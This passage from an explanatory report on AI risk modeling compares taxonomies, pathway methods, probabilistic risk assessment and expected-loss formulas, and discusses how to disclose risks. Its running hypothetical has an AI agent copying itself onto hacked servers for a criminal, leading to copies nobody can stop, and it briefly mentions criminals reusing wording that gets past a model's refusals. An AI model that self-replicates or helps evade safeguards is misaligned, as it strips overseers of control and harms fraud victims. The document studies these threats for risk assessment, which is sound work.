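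*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* does include events. It gives six catastrophic risks a hazard, an event and a consequence. For CBRN risks, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. It then classifies each risk on seven dimensions, which work like facets. Two of the six risks show how this turns out:

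| Dimension | Question | CBRN | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Is it deliberate? | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed or fail at its task? | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Do humans or AI systems cause it? | Humans | Variable |
| Polarity | Is there one agent or several? | Single-agent | Variable |
| Linearity | Is the pathway a simple chain? | Linear | Linear |
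| Reach | Does the harm spread to outsiders? | Internalized | Externalized |
| Order | Is the harm direct or a knock-on effect? | First-order | First-order |

The answers help a reader choose safeguards. If a risk is intentional, a developer can check customers' identities. If it is non-linear, with feedback loops and cascading effects, the paper suggests STPA, the method that starts from unacceptable losses.

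Some of the answers are debatable. "Internalized" means that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved in the activity, which is a poor description of the victims of a biological attack. The event field also suits sudden disasters better than gradual harm. According to the paper, no single event triggers environmental harm, which builds up over time. For geopolitical risk, the only entry in the event field is that any event could be the trigger.

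### Pathways

A record with one field per unit is too simple for a pathway with several events and several barriers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace that covers the whole pathway. Assessors start with "aspects" of an AI system, which include its capabilities, domain knowledge (such as expertise in biology) and affordances. They then trace how these could lead to harm in an *impact domain*, the part of the world that would be harmed.

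Assessors work both forward from a capability and backward from a harm, as engineers do with a bow-tie diagram. In the voice fraud, they could start with the ability to imitate voices and ask what harm it could do, or start with the stolen money and work back through the payment and the phone call to the system features that made the call possible. If both searches lead to the phone line, cutting it off would break the link between the capability and the theft.

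Assessors then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card. The assessors also write down their evidence and assumptions, so a reader who disagrees with a result can look for the step that produced it.

Units can still mix at the most detailed level of this scheme. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* defines individual "AI hazards" as potential harms or vulnerabilities, so a weakness in a system and the damage it leads to could both count as hazards.

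Other researchers put numbers on particular scenarios. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe one such approach, from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Analysts choose representative scenarios and estimate the harm without AI, using historical data. Experts then judge how much an AI system would change each part of the estimate, taking account of its scores on relevant tests. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

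$$\text{Expected yearly loss} = \text{attempts per year} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{loss per success}$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that criminals attempt 1,000 phone frauds a year without AI, and that 2% succeed and take $50,000 each. The expected loss is $1 million a year. If voice cloning triples the number of attempts and doubles the success rate, the expected loss rises to $6 million. This calculation counts the capability only through the $5 million increase in fraud losses, so nobody can add it to the fraud as a separate item.

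A related model of AI-assisted cyberattacks separates four ways AI can add to the harm: more attackers, more attacks by each attacker, a higher chance of success at each step, and more damage from each attack. These need different responses. For example, better defenses reduce the chance of success but may do little to reduce the number of attempts.

### The three developers as typed records

The three invented developers all want to stop an AI agent from copying itself onto hacked servers for a criminal. On a mixed list, A and B seemed to cover the same risk, and C seemed to ignore loss of control. Suppose that all three instead fill in the same form, naming each step they have in mind and marking the one they check:

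| Field | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | The model can copy itself (tested) | Not stated | A customer asks it to copy itself |
| Barrier | Not stated | Not stated | The model refuses (tested) |
| Event | The model copies itself | The model copies itself | The model copies itself for a customer |
| Consequence | Not stated | Nobody can stop the copies (estimated) | Nobody can stop the copies |
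| Harm | Not stated | Not stated | Scam victims lose money |
| Threshold | Succeeds in half of trials | 1 in 10,000 a year | More than 1 in 1,000 requests get through |

A and B no longer falsely match, because the form shows that A tests a source, B estimates a consequence, and they share only the event in between.

C also no longer appears to omit loss of control. It has no heading for it, but its record lists copies that nobody can stop as the consequence to prevent. The record also shows the limit of C's coverage, since the only source it lists is a customer's request.

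Separate lists would have fixed only the false match. They would have put replication among the sources and loss of control among the risks, but they would not have linked C's work on customer requests to loss of control.

The form doesn't make the thresholds comparable, because A counts trials, B counts years and C counts requests. Suppose one model sits exactly at the thresholds of both A and C, so it copies itself in half of its attempts and lets through one harmful request in 1,000. If customers make $N$ requests for it to copy itself in a year, and nobody can stop the copies in 1% of cases, the expected number of losses of control per year is:

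$$N \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{N}{200{,}000}$$

With 20 requests a year, this is one in 10,000, exactly B's threshold. With 1,000 requests, it is one in 200, 50 times B's threshold. The three developers could be equally strict or differ widely in strictness, depending on numbers that aren't in the form.

Even with those numbers, the result would be rough, because it assumes that A's laboratory results hold on real servers and that a criminal who finds wording that gets past C's safeguards doesn't reuse it.

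### Many sources, many harms

A risk source can lead to several harms, which may also have other sources. Leone de Castris's *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations* lists risk sources in a table with the "hazards" they may lead to. Inaccurate outputs appear in three rows, for data, the model, and the system's interaction with its environment. Anyone who added up the hazards row by row would count inaccurate outputs three times.

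The table links groups rather than individual entries. The row for data has four sources, including data quality and data security, and six hazards, including inaccurate outputs and data theft. The reader has to guess which of the 24 possible links hold. Poor data quality can make outputs inaccurate, but it is hard to see how it would lead to theft. Uuk and colleagues list 50 sources and 13 types of risk, which makes 650 possible links, and the main text of their paper has no table connecting them.

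Giving each harm a single reference number, as banks do for losses, prevents double counting, but someone still has to decide which links are real. Uuk and colleagues find that large-scale risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually, so many of the links will be uncertain.

### The labor of adding probabilities

The work grows faster than the number of steps, because steps can depend on each other. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten parameters has 45. For $n$ parameters, the number of pairs is:

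$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Most current models avoid this work by assuming that the parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If an attack needs two steps and each works half the time, the attack succeeds 25% of the time when the steps are independent. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the attack succeeds 50% of the time, so assuming independence would halve the estimated risk.

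Experts who understand both AI and the relevant field, such as biology, are also scarce. Some researchers have used language models to simulate experts, but then the estimates of AI risk come from the same kind of system that the researchers are assessing.

A shared catalog of steps would save some of this work. In cybersecurity, analysts can take the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of what real attackers do. According to Jackson and colleagues, no equivalent exists for CBRN risks, harmful manipulation or loss of control. Two teams modeling loss of control would each have to invent their own steps and then work out whether they match.

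### Blank fields

A form with more fields will have more blanks. In the summary table of *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, nine of the 42 answers are "variable". Sometimes this means the answer depends on the case. For example, the entity behind a cyberattack is variable because a person or an AI system could carry it out. But the paper also uses "variable" for dimensions that aren't particularly relevant to a risk.

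"Not stated" in the developers' records is ambiguous in a similar way. A developer may not have thought about who would be harmed, may have considered it and found no evidence, or may be keeping the answer secret. A form could offer separate marks for "does not apply", "depends", "unknown" and "withheld". This would add almost no work and would stop readers from treating every blank as an oversight.

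Pressure to fill in every field can do more harm than leaving some blank. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that extra detail is worthwhile when data is poor, because it can give a false sense of accuracy. If B has no evidence about how well its shutdown works, "unknown" is more useful than a guess of 1%.

### Sensitive details

A complete pathway to a biological attack could help someone carry it out. The workshop participants therefore favored tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the general findings and only trusted technical bodies see the detailed scenarios. The EU Code already does part of this by requiring signatories to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety frameworks.

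Participants also suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to share than its numbers, which may be more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere. For the three developers, an outsider could find the false match and the false gap from the structure alone, but would also need the numbers, including how often the safeguards fail, to compare thresholds. A public record could therefore show what each developer covers and leave a trusted body to judge who is stricter.

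A developer also has a reason to leave the field blank if it doesn't yet have a safeguard for a danger, because describing the danger might lead to lawsuits or damage its reputation. The participants proposed legal protection for those who disclose such risks in good faith.

### Open questions about structure, scope and validation

Jackson and colleagues focus on catastrophic misuse, such as cyber and CBRN attacks, and on parts of the loss-of-control problem. The 22 experts at their workshop left several basic questions open.

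Analysts have not agreed on how to draw a pathway. They can use an event tree, which branches forward from a starting event; a fault tree, which works back from a failure; or a Bayesian network, in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that feed into it. If two organizations model the same danger with different diagrams, comparing the results takes extra work. A standard Bayesian network can't directly represent feedback loops, such as attackers who change tactics after defenders respond. Most current models also show a single moment, so they go out of date as attacks and defenses change.

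The total depends on which scenarios analysts model. If they model only ten of 50 ways of losing control, their estimate is closer to a minimum than to the true risk. Developers can use a minimum to compare two safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a model safe. Jackson and colleagues say there are no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient.

Validating these models is even harder, because the catastrophes in them have not happened, whereas insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods. Analysts can use two methods, though neither shows that the whole pathway is right. They can vary an uncertain number to see whether the result changes much, and they can test parts of a model, for instance by comparing its estimates with a trial in which novice hackers attempt a task with an AI system's help.

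The workshop participants mostly expected the field to need several models. Two models might disagree about the yearly damage from cyberattacks but agree on which of three safeguards would prevent the most damage. Jackson and colleagues argue that this agreement may matter more than the exact figure to a developer choosing between safeguards.

### Do organizations agree more when they use these designs?

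Uuk and colleagues, the AIRO paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, and Jackson and colleagues report no test of whether organizations agree more when they use these designs.

Three members of Uuk's team independently decided which documents to include, which shows care in choosing sources but not agreement about the categories. AIRO's designers checked its logic with software, applied it to three cases and found that 22 of the 63 citing studies they analyzed had reused it. This is good evidence that people find the format useful, but it doesn't show that two companies would fill in the record the same way for the same system.

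*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies the gradual loss of control as "variable" in both competency and order in its text, but as "competent" and "first-order" in its summary table. This is a small reason to doubt that different organizations would classify risks consistently, since they will probably differ if one author's classifications can differ within a single paper.

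A direct test of typed forms against mixed lists would be fairly simple. Researchers could give safety teams at several companies the same description of an AI system and the same scenario. Half of the teams would use a mixed list and half a typed form, and each team would record which steps it thinks its own safeguards cover. Outsiders would then use those answers to identify matches and gaps between companies, and the researchers would check the outsiders' conclusions by interviewing the teams. If the typed forms worked, outsiders who used them would make fewer mistakes than those who used the mixed lists.
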